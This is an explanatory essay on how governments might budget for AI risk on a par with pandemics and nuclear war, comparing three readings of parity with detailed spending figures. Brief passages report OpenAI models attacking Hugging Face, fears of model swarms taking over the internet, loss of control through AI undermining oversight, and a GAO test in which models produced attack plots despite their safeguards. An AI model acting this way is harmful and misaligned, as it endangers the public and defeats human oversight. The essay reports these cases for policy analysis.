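# What treating AI as a peer of pandemics and nuclear war would mean for budgets and institutions

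## What the comparison claims and three ways to read it

Parity between artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics and nuclear war is the idea that governments should give the danger from advanced AI the same weight as the two older hazards when they set budgets and build institutions. Its usual source is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...".

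Several hundred people signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Some signatories had experience with the older hazards, such as Angela Kane, once the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a center on strategic weapons. Their signatures matter because AI researchers have no special expertise in judging how bad a nuclear war would be.

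The sentence contains no sum of money, institution or probability. It is also addressed to no one, so a finance ministry and a UN agency could each assume that the other should act. The comparison is lopsided because it sets extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size. The center deliberately kept the text short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts worried about them. Gupta, an ethicist quoted in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, criticized such letters in 2023, saying that they drain attention and lack "tangible action".

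The center went further than the signatories had when it headlined its press release with the claim that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about size, while the signed sentence uses only the word "alongside". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed to the world's cooperation against nuclear war and asked for "the same level of effort" on future AI, which could mean money, staff or treaties.

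### What kind of hazard each one is

In most of this literature, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large stated share of humanity, often 10 percent. Extinction means that everyone dies. AI, pandemics and nuclear war could all in principle cause a catastrophe, but in different ways.

Nuclear war is an act of governments, whether deliberate or accidental, and nine states have the weapons. Building them takes uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, and outsiders can count missiles and bombers, which has made treaties and inspections workable. But the last US-Russian agreement has expired, leaving the two countries' strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). One bomb can kill hundreds of thousands of people. A large exchange could kill far more through hunger, because soot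 from burning cities would dim the sun and cut harvests. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasters have almost no past cases on which to base estimates.

A pandemic occurs when a germ to which few people are immune spreads across continents. It can start without an enemy, usually when a germ jumps from animals to people, though a laboratory accident or a deliberate release could also start one. Health officials can learn from past pandemics such as the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, and Covid-19, which killed millions. They can also do a good deal after a pandemic begins, using vaccines, isolation and hospital beds, whereas a government has few options once nuclear missiles have been launched.

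Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a commercial product built by a few private companies. Because it is software, anyone with a copy can make more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". People who fear an AI catastrophe usually worry about either deliberate misuse or loss of human control.

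Misuse means someone uses a model to do harm they could not do alone. In November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and got "viable" attack plots despite the models' safeguards, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A plot is still some way from a weapon, and an early-2025 expert report, summarised by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025), left it unclear how well AI instructions capture the practical difficulty of producing and delivering a chemical or biological agent. Models have improved a great deal since that report.

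Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. According to the report that Carrier Management summarised, this could happen if systems actively undermine oversight or if people stop paying attention. The most discussed incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei cited it that September in an essay, covered in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of models could take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. That would be a historic economic disaster, but several further things would have to happen before it led to extinction, the risk the 2023 signatories named.

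### Three readings of parity

*Parity by amount* means spending similar sums on each hazard. An auditor can check it with simple arithmetic once people agree on what to count. Its weakness is that responses to different hazards have different prices. A missile submarine costs billions of dollars and a team of model testers costs millions, but that gap reflects the price of steel and salaries more than anyone's view of the danger.

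*Parity by function* means that each hazard has bodies doing the same jobs: research, testing, inspection, warning, response and treaty work. Budgets can differ enormously as long as each job gets done. Hendrycks came closest to this reading when he asked governments to "put guardrails in place and set up institutions". These jobs may not carry over to AI, however. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI model, which is a file that can be copied in minutes.

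*Parity by return* means dividing money among hazards so that the last dollar spent on each reduces expected harm by the same amount. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. If H(x) is the expected deaths per year from a hazard when a government spends x on it, parity by return holds when the slope of H is the same for every hazard, so that moving a dollar from one to another would not reduce expected deaths. The size of a hazard matters only through that slope, so an enormous danger that money cannot reduce would get nothing.

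An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a country spends $1,200 million a year on three hazards, A, B and C. Hazards A and B have a body for each of the six jobs, while C has bodies only for research and testing. Each missing body would cost $20 million a year. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that doubling a budget halves what the last $10 million achieves.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
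|---|---|---|---|
| Budget now | $800m | $300m | $100m |
| Jobs with a body to do them | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deaths averted by the last $10m | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Budget under parity by amount | $400m | $400m | $400m |
| Budget under parity by function | $800m | $300m | $180m |
| Budget under parity by return | $400m | $750m | $50m |

Three officials could each truthfully say they had put C alongside A and B, yet set different budgets for it. One who wants equal funding quadruples C's budget. One who wants C to have the same functions as the others adds $80 million. One who wants equal returns halves C's budget and moves the money to B, after which the last $10 million spent on any of the three averts ten deaths.

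The cut to C depends on how many deaths the last $10 million spent on it averted. If that spending averted 50 deaths instead of 5, equal returns would require about $364 million for C, close to the equal-amounts figure. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI, so any claim of parity by return relies on an estimate, and two honest estimates could differ by more than the factor of ten used here.

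### Who has used the comparison since 2023

Early users of the comparison focused on nuclear weapons. In March 2024 the firm Gladstone AI delivered a report that the US State Department had commissioned. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes its warning of an "extinction-level threat to the human species" and its claim that advanced AI could destabilise the world "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". The report was meant to get Washington to act quickly. According to Claims Journal (2024), Gladstone blamed much of the danger on competition among the leading laboratories, so it was comparing AI to the nuclear arms race as well as to the bomb.

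The international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 stressed safety, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) describes this shift and approves of it for the time being, because resources were scarce and other AI risks were more urgent. This argument is about the return on spending. It accepts that the danger may be real but holds that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

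In 2026, American officials mostly talked about AI as a tool for hostile actors. At a Senate hearing in March, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard cited a data-extortion operation carried out with an AI tool (Defense One, 2026). Congress took up the risk of losing control of AI after the Hugging Face attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

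On 31 August 2026, just before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the House Intelligence Committee also warned about AI in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*. One of the review's 20 recommendations concerns "Black Swan" risks from AI. The members wrote that advanced models "amplify existing risks", above all terrorism, and could make it easier for a rogue actor to build a bioweapon. They compared AI with September 11, quoting Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins, who had told them that AI presents a similar challenge to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks.

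The document is a useful test of parity. Its recommendation on AI risk includes no budget and no new body. It only calls for policymakers to "carefully consider" prevention and for the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Another recommendation does ask Congress for money and a new unit, but these are meant to help the agencies acquire technology, including AI. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) made the same complaint in harsher terms.

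Two weeks later President Trump rejected the premise. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traced the story to allies such as David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, who had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the motive was the coming election and the threat that open-source AI poses to the big laboratories.

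The president's question weakens his conclusion. People are usually more believable when they argue against their own interest, and two of the 2023 signatories did so that same weekend. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". The motive Sacks suggests is a stronger objection, since rules that burden everyone can suit the firms already ahead. But the administration's conduct did not match the word "hoax", because it took some of the action that the comparison implies. In the same run of posts, the president took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models.

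In November, the Government Accountability Office's test prompted the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee to begin preparing hearings, again about AI misuse, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

### Is AI a separate hazard at all?

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026) makes the committee's point about amplifying existing risks more carefully. Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, wrote it after 18 months of joint work between the federation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and other large-scale dangers. The two groups had held roundtables on AI's effects in nuclear, biological, cyber and military affairs. Kellett concluded that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks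 that already exist".

The federation's *Converging Risks* explains the mechanism by treating risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. AI may raise all three at once. If it raised each by half, the risk would more than triple, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. On this view, a budget line for "AI risk" wrongly treats it as a separate kind of risk. The money belongs with the people who guard launch systems, watch for outbreaks and defend networks, and a separate line would either count their work twice or miss it. A blunter sceptic, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held that only nuclear war had ever posed a real existential threat.

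The signatories would probably grant much of this for misuse. If a terrorist causes a pandemic with an AI-designed virus, health agencies will have to deal with it. The signatories would base their reply on loss of control, which has no older counterpart. Rendall and colleagues write in their paper on the AI race that being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war are familiar dangers from past arms races, while losing control of the future to more intelligent agents is new. Kellett left room for this by writing that AI doesn't "simply" introduce a new category. *Converging Risks* goes further and acknowledges that failures of oversight could produce AI systems that are themselves the threat.

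So the disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to become actors in their own right. The objection weakens parity by amount the most, because the AI total depends on whether it includes officials who work on AI inside nuclear or health agencies. It does little to weaken parity by function, because neither a nuclear regulator nor a health ministry is set up to test frontier models, and the federation itself recommends stronger testing, incident reporting and model security.

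### The order of work

Someone who has to act on the 2023 sentence, or judge whether a government has, can start with the money, since parity by amount is the easiest reading to check. This involves counting public spending on nuclear war, pandemics and then AI risk by the same rules. Checking parity by function means comparing institutions, first national agencies, then monitoring, then international bodies. Parity by return requires some ranking of the hazards, for which governments and economists can use national risk registers (which score hazards by likelihood and impact), expert probabilities and cost-benefit analysis. It makes sense to price a programme only after these steps, and then to check the price against what went wrong when governments built up quickly in the past.

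## Counting public spending on nuclear war and pandemics

To check parity by amount, an official needs totals for nuclear war and pandemics to compare with the AI figure, but nobody publishes them ready-made. In the United States, the nuclear money sits mostly with the Pentagon and the Department of Energy and the pandemic money with the health department, and each agency describes its work in its own terms. Totals drawn from the same American nuclear budgets could differ by a factor of about thirty, depending on whether they include submarines and missiles.

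### The counting rule

What each sum buys matters most. *Prevention* money pays for stopping the event, for example by locking up plutonium or inspecting reactors. *Response* money pays for limiting the harm. It includes vaccines bought years in advance, since they have most of their effect after an outbreak begins. *Deterrence* money pays for nuclear forces meant to discourage an attack. Some budget lines mix these purposes and have to be labeled as mixed for the count to be fair.

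The next choice is whether to count requests or appropriations. Each year the US president requests money from Congress, which then decides how much to appropriate. Requests get more news coverage, but Congress often ignores them. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $27.4 billion for warhead work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains American warheads. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $22.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Requests can also understate spending. The administration tried to end federal grants for hospital preparedness in fiscal 2026, but Congress kept funding them.

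Congress has not finished its spending bills for fiscal 2027. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that a stopgap law keeps the government open until 11 December and that lawmakers expect to pass another. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so the fiscal 2026 appropriations still apply.

The count should exclude one-off money, or at least list it separately, because it can distort comparisons between years. The B-21 bomber, for example, got $5.6 billion in regular appropriations for fiscal 2026 and a one-off $4.5 billion from a budget law passed in the summer of 2025. The administration wants $6.1 billion for fiscal 2027, which is 9 percent more than the regular 2026 appropriation but 40 percent less than the 2026 total.

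Pandemics raise the same problem in a more extreme form, because governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then stop. Some emergency money also goes to unexpected agencies. The coronavirus relief law of March 2020 gave $21 million to the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams in the western states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). There is precedent for leaving out emergency money, since the totals in the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) generally exclude it.

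The aim is to learn what a government spends in an ordinary year, before a disaster, and Covid-19 spending is a poor guide to that. Leaving it out makes pandemic spending look smaller than it has been over the past decade.

### Nuclear forces

The most quoted figure for American nuclear spending covers only the Pentagon. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) puts the fiscal 2027 request for nuclear weapons and delivery systems at $71.4 billion, up 15 percent from the $62 billion requested a year earlier. That figure excludes warheads, which the Department of Energy funds. Adding the request for warhead work from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration brings the fiscal 2027 total to about $98.8 billion.

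That figure is a request, and there is no appropriated total to use instead, because Congress votes on submarines, bombers and missiles separately. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) lists some of the largest items for fiscal 2026, including $9.6 billion in regular appropriations for the Columbia-class submarine and $5.3 billion for the Sentinel missile. The list doesn't cover the full cost of nuclear forces, which also need crews, bases, fuel and repairs.

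The best available figure for fiscal 2026 therefore combines the Pentagon's $62 billion request with the $20.4 billion that Congress appropriated for warheads, for a total of about $82 billion. This total breaks the counting rule twice, because the Pentagon figure is a request and part of it is one-off money. It also leaves out $3.9 billion of one-off money for warheads, most of which the NNSA planned to commit during fiscal 2026. *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget* (Liang 2025) used the request for both departments and got $87 billion.

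The longer-term figure is similar: the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, projected $946 billion for nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Roughly 44 percent of that is for operating and sustaining forces, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Proposes Trillion Dollar Defense Budget*. The projection is probably too low, because it assumed that Sentinel would run 37 percent over its original $77.8 billion estimate, and a later Pentagon review put the overrun at 81 percent. The difference is about $34 billion, though some of it may fall outside the ten years.

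The usual source for worldwide spending on nuclear weapons is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which has published an annual count since 2020. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) put spending by the nine nuclear-armed states at $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19 percent. The United States spent $69.2 billion, or 58 percent of the total. China spent $13.5 billion, the United Kingdom $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together spent about $6 billion.

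ICAN wants nuclear weapons abolished, so its figures are worth checking. Liang's $87 billion was a 26 percent increase on the Biden administration's last request, which implies about $69 billion for fiscal 2025, almost exactly ICAN's figure for the United States. Both counts may come from the same budget documents, so the match shows only that ICAN did not inflate the official numbers.

The Chinese figure is much less certain. China publishes no reliable data on its nuclear spending, so ICAN assumed that nuclear weapons take 4 percent of the country's military spending, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. China has been enlarging its arsenal since then. If the true share were 6 percent, Chinese nuclear spending would be about $20 billion. That would raise the world total by only about 6 percent, because the United States accounts for so much of it.

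### Preventing nuclear war and limiting its damage

The main American account for prevention is the NNSA's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account, which received $2.37 billion for fiscal 2026. It funds work to remove weapons-usable uranium from civilian sites, help other countries guard nuclear material and catch smugglers, and develop ways to detect secret weapons work or a nuclear explosion. Research and development is the largest item, at $809 million.

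The account also pays for counterterrorism and emergency teams, which cost $531 million. Their work is partly prevention, since they try to find a stolen or improvised bomb before it goes off, and partly response. The fiscal 2027 request would raise the account by 1 percent, but within it the nonproliferation programmes would lose $194 million (10 percent), while counterterrorism and incident response would gain $154 million (29 percent). The NNSA attributes some of the cut to money left over from 2026 and to work moving into other accounts. The House committee proposed $2.08 billion for the account, about 12 percent below the current level.

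The Pentagon runs a smaller programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began by helping former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Liang reports that the administration wants to cut it by 22 percent to $221 million, which implies a budget of about $283 million this year. Most of the cut would fall on the programme's biological work, so part of its budget belongs under pandemics.

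The NNSA account and Cooperative Threat Reduction together total about $2.65 billion for preventing and responding to nuclear attack. This sum omits spending on diplomats and intelligence agencies, as well as American payments to international bodies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shouldn't go into this total, although people often cite it as a model for AI regulation. It licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, including the country's 94 power reactors, to prevent accidents and keep materials secure. It received $971.5 million for fiscal 2026. Fees from licence holders cover $819.4 million of this, and taxpayers cover the other $152.1 million. Anyone comparing the commission with an AI regulator should decide in advance which figure to use, because the full budget is more than six times the taxpayers' share.

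The totals here leave out missile defence, although it counts as response spending under the definitions above because interceptors limit the harm from an attack already under way. The administration requested $85.8 billion for it for fiscal 2027, more than it requested for the Pentagon's nuclear forces. But much of that would replace shorter-range interceptors fired in the war against Iran, and the administration hoped to get much of the total from another one-off law. If included, missile defence would far outweigh every other response figure, and the spending mostly concerns conventional missiles.

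### The international nuclear bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which its member states pay through compulsory dues. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating budget, to nuclear verification. This is chiefly safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The rest of the budget pays for reactor safety, medicine, farming, administration and other work.

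The 39 percent figure understates the cost of safeguards because it leaves out the accountants, translators and building that inspectors also need. If administrative costs are divided among the other programmes in proportion to their size, verification takes about half of the budget, or roughly €219 million.

The IAEA's income is shrinking in real terms. Member states froze the 2026 budget at its 2025 cash level, which the agency counts as a 3.8 percent cut after inflation. The draft for 2027 repeats the freeze, which the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, called "another reduction of 3.8%". Some members also pay late or not at all. The EU complained that €124.2 million in regular dues was outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. Meanwhile, the agency says it has more nuclear material and facilities under safeguards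 than ever before.

The test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a global network that monitors for nuclear explosions, although the treaty has not entered into force. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million and it has just over 300 staff, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. Its members chose a cash freeze for 2026 and 2027, according to its annual report (CTBTO 2026). In June 2026 they were still negotiating an update to the 2027 figures.

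The IAEA's verification work and the whole test-ban organisation together cost about $330 million a year, at the exchange rate of about $1.12 to the euro implied by ICAN's figures for France. The nuclear-armed states therefore spent about $360 on nuclear weapons for every dollar that went to these two international checks.

### Pandemics

Most American money for pandemic countermeasures goes through the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an office in the health department that received about $3.69 billion for fiscal 2026. Its main programmes form a supply chain. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through the late stages of development, where private investors see little profit. Project BioShield buys products for use in an emergency, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them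 along with other medical supplies.

ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) lists $944 million for BARDA, $850 million for Project BioShield and $938 million for the stockpile in fiscal 2026, plus $308 million for pandemic influenza. ASPR adjusted these figures to match a proposed reorganisation that would move salaries and central costs into a separate line, so they can differ from the amounts in the appropriations law.

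The four lines add up to $3.04 billion, but only the influenza line is purely for pandemics. The others also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and ASPR plans its purchases around 17 threats identified by the Department of Homeland Security. An anthrax vaccine or a treatment for radiation sickness may be well worth having, but neither would help much against a new respiratory virus. Congress set aside $10 million of BARDA's budget for "Disease X", health officials' name for a pathogen nobody has identified yet. The administration would drop that item in 2027.

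Budget line names can also mislead. The fiscal 2027 request would raise the line called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense from about $2 million to $327 million. Almost all of the increase would go to a reserve of pharmaceutical ingredients, which the administration created to protect the supply of essential medicines and encourage domestic production. The reserve could help in a pandemic, but it also guards against trade disputes and factory failures. The same request would cut BARDA's budget by 31 percent and Project BioShield's by 15 percent. ASPR's total budget would appear to fall by $356 million, but without the ingredients reserve the cut would be about $680 million, or 18 percent.

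Public health preparedness also depends on people and hospital beds. ASPR's programmes to prepare hospitals received about $307 million for fiscal 2026, of which the administration wants to keep $30 million. Separately, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave state and local health departments $735 million in preparedness grants in fiscal 2024.

Nearly all of this money is for response. American spending on preventing pandemics is scattered among agencies and hard to add up. It includes work on safer laboratories, disease surveillance in animals and controls on dangerous research. The biological part of Cooperative Threat Reduction is one of the few identifiable budget lines, and it faces a cut.

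The British government uses a broader definition. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, covers diseases of animals and plants as well as people, and deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks. When the government published the strategy, it put its spending in the area at about £1.5 billion a year, or around $2 billion. That is about a sixth of what ICAN estimates Britain spent on nuclear weapons in 2025.

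The United States, the largest government donor to the World Health Organization (WHO), gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, member states approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, down from the $5.3 billion the WHO had first proposed. As with the IAEA, counting the whole budget would overstate spending on pandemics, because the WHO also works on childbirth, cancer, tobacco and much else.

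Other international bodies deal more directly with outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, makes grants to help poorer countries with laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, drew up a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026, or $700 million a year. The $3.5 billion was a fundraising target, so it is closer to a budget request than an appropriation.

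The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million according to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022, member states agreed to add one post to its three-person support unit. The budget is small partly because the convention has no inspectorate, but the IAEA spends more than a hundred times that amount on verification.

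In a 2022 paper for the G20 group of large economies, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness would require $31.1 billion a year worldwide, with $26.4 billion for national systems and $4.7 billion for global work such as surveillance networks and vaccine research. After allowing for existing spending and for what countries could add themselves, they found that poorer countries and global bodies would need at least $10.5 billion a year more in international money. In 2021, a G20 panel had asked for an increase of $15 billion a year.

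Both are cost estimates. The G20 paper priced a list of things a prepared world would have, but did not measure how many deaths each would avert. The estimates are therefore more relevant to parity by function than to parity by return. For scale, nuclear-armed states increased their weapons spending by $16.8 billion in 2025 alone, more than the whole $10.5 billion gap.

### The figures side by side

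The table gives the latest figure for each item and marks the figures that are requests, plans or estimates. Years are US federal fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year. Sums are not adjusted for inflation.

| Item | Year | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear, United States** | | | |
| Pentagon nuclear forces | Fiscal 2027 (request) | $71.4bn | Deterrence |
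| Pentagon nuclear forces | Fiscal 2026 (request) | $62bn | Deterrence |
| NNSA warhead work | Fiscal 2026 | $20.4bn | Deterrence |
| NNSA nonproliferation account | Fiscal 2026 | $2.37bn | Prevention, some response |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Fiscal 2026 (derived) | about $283m | Prevention, partly biological |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fiscal 2026 | $971.5m ($152.1m after fees) | Civilian safety, outside the totals |
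| **Nuclear, world and international** | | | |
| Weapons, nine states | 2025 (estimate) | $118.8bn | Deterrence |
| IAEA regular budget | 2026 | €442.1m | Mixed |
| IAEA verification | 2026 | €171.4m | Prevention |
| Test-ban treaty organisation | 2026 | $139.3m | Prevention |
| **Pandemics, national** | | | |
| ASPR, all programmes | Fiscal 2026 | $3.69bn | Mostly response |
| BARDA | Fiscal 2026 | $944m | Response |
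| Project BioShield | Fiscal 2026 | $850m | Response |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Fiscal 2026 | $938m | Response |
| Pandemic influenza | Fiscal 2026 | $308m | Response |
| Hospital readiness | Fiscal 2026 | $307m | Response |
| CDC grants to states | Fiscal 2024 | $735m | Response |
| UK biological security | 2023 | about £1.5bn a year | Mixed |
| **Pandemics, international** | | | |
| WHO core budget | 2026–27 | $4.2bn over two years | Mixed, mostly other health work |
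| Pandemic Fund grants | 2023 and 2024 rounds | $885m in all | Prevention and response |
| CEPI | 2022–26 (plan) | $3.5bn over five years | Response |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2020 | $1.4m | Prevention |
| Preparedness need, worldwide | 2022 (estimate) | $31.1bn a year | Prevention and response |

Adding the rows would count some spending twice. For example, the five ASPR programmes are part of the ASPR total, and the American weapons budget is part of the world figure.

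### The nuclear total without deterrence

The United States budgeted about $85 billion to address nuclear danger in fiscal 2026, if deterrence is counted. Deterrence made up $82 billion of that, or 97 percent, and the other $2.65 billion was for prevention and response.

Excluding deterrence reverses which hazard receives more money. With deterrence included, the country spends about 23 times as much on nuclear danger as ASPR spends on health emergencies. Without it, ASPR's budget is about 40 percent larger than nuclear spending, and adding the CDC's grants would widen the gap. Some of ASPR's money buys treatments for radiation injuries and arguably belongs on the nuclear side. Moving it there would narrow the gap.

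So an official who wants AI spending to match nuclear spending could be asking for $85 billion or for less than $3 billion. The larger sum is more than twenty times ASPR's budget, and the smaller one would pay for a large agency.

Figures between the two totals are defensible, because the deterrence budget also pays for things that make an accidental or unauthorised explosion less likely. The NNSA spent $1.25 billion of its warhead money in fiscal 2026 on guards and physical security, and $449 million on moving weapons and materials safely. Counting both as prevention brings the smaller total to about $4.3 billion. Command and control systems could also be counted, since reliable communications reduce the chance that a president acts on a false alarm. The Congressional Budget Office expects modernising them to take a tenth of its ten-year total, or about $9.5 billion a year. Including that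 brings prevention and response to about $14 billion, roughly a sixth of the whole, though this count is generous because the same systems would also transmit an order to launch.

### Does deterrence reduce the risk?

Governments with nuclear weapons believe that spending on their nuclear forces helps prevent nuclear war. They reason that a leader who expects devastating retaliation won't attack, so forces that can survive a first strike lower the probability of war. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, defended the fiscal 2027 request to senators in these terms, saying that "if you get that wrong, you get everything else wrong" (quoted in Lopez (2026), *War Department's $1.5 Trillion Budget Proposal Includes Sizable Nuclear Triad Investment*). On this view, a count of spending on preventing nuclear war should include deterrence, just as a count of pandemic spending should include vaccines.

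ICAN takes the opposite view, that the weapons are the hazard. Governments pay to build and maintain the weapons that a nuclear war requires, whereas viruses exist without public funding. A new missile may discourage an enemy, but it also adds to the stock that a war would use. DW's *SIPRI* (2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the world's arsenals, has similarly warned that risks are intensifying as governments turn to nuclear deterrence.

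The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is what one would expect if deterrence works, but it might also be the result of leaders' moral revulsion or of luck. Nobody can say how much each explanation contributes, because there is no second history to compare.

National deterrence budgets don't add up to a global safety budget. An American submarine may make the United States safer and Russia less safe, and Russia may respond with a submarine of its own. ICAN's world total of $118.8 billion would include both purchases, though the two countries could end up no safer than before. The total measures how much states spend on weapons, and it would be a mistake to read it as the world's investment in avoiding nuclear war.

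Higher spending also often buys no extra deterrence. Liang reports that the Navy's estimate for building its 12 Columbia-class submarines rose from $126.4 billion to $146.4 billion in two years, for the same 12 submarines. Someone who believes that deterrence works and that 12 is the right number has no reason to think the extra $20 billion made anyone safer. Yet if deterrence is counted under parity by amount, the increase would raise the sum that AI spending is supposed to match.

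The total without deterrence is better for a comparison with AI because it covers work that has a plausible counterpart in the other two fields, such as inspection, detection, research and emergency response. The deterrence figure should still appear beside it, because some readers will think it belongs in the total. To be consistent, however, anyone who counts building nuclear weapons as reducing nuclear risk would also have to let a government count its military AI programmes as spending on AI risk. That government could then report high spending on AI risk without having tested any models for safety.

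## Counting public spending on AI risk

Governments spend far more on AI than on guarding against its risks, and both kinds of spending often come out of the same budget line. Counting spending on AI risk by the rules already used for nuclear war and pandemics therefore takes one extra step. For each item, an official can ask whether the government would still spend the money if it knew that advanced AI could never cause a catastrophe. If it would, the money promotes or uses AI and doesn't belong in the total.

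### Money for AI and money for AI risk

The biggest American AI funding announcement of 2026 was the government's July pledge of $5 billion to increase the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). None of this counts as spending on AI risk, because officials would want faster science whether or not AI was dangerous. It may not be new money for science either, because the president's science adviser told Congress at the same time that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

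Defence contracts belong in the same group. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security. Some of that money may go on testing, since the military needs its software to work, but the Pentagon is mainly buying capability.

The British budget of 28 October 2026 is harder to sort. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms", which is two very different things in one sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a breakdown. Four items come under security:

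- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and funds safety research
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which would use AI agents to defend networks

These add up to £415 million, but only the £120 million clearly passes the test. Britain would need cyber defences without advanced AI, although AI has made the need more urgent. The biosecurity item includes £65 million for watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. This is pandemic spending, so listing it under both hazards would count it twice. The other £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models, but these aren't public money,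 and they cost the companies less than their list price.

Treating the £700 million headline as Britain's new spending on AI risk would overstate that spending almost sixfold. The government's previous plan could be misread in the same way. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists £240 million for UK AISI as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which mostly pays for computing power and support for British AI firms.

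### What governments spend now

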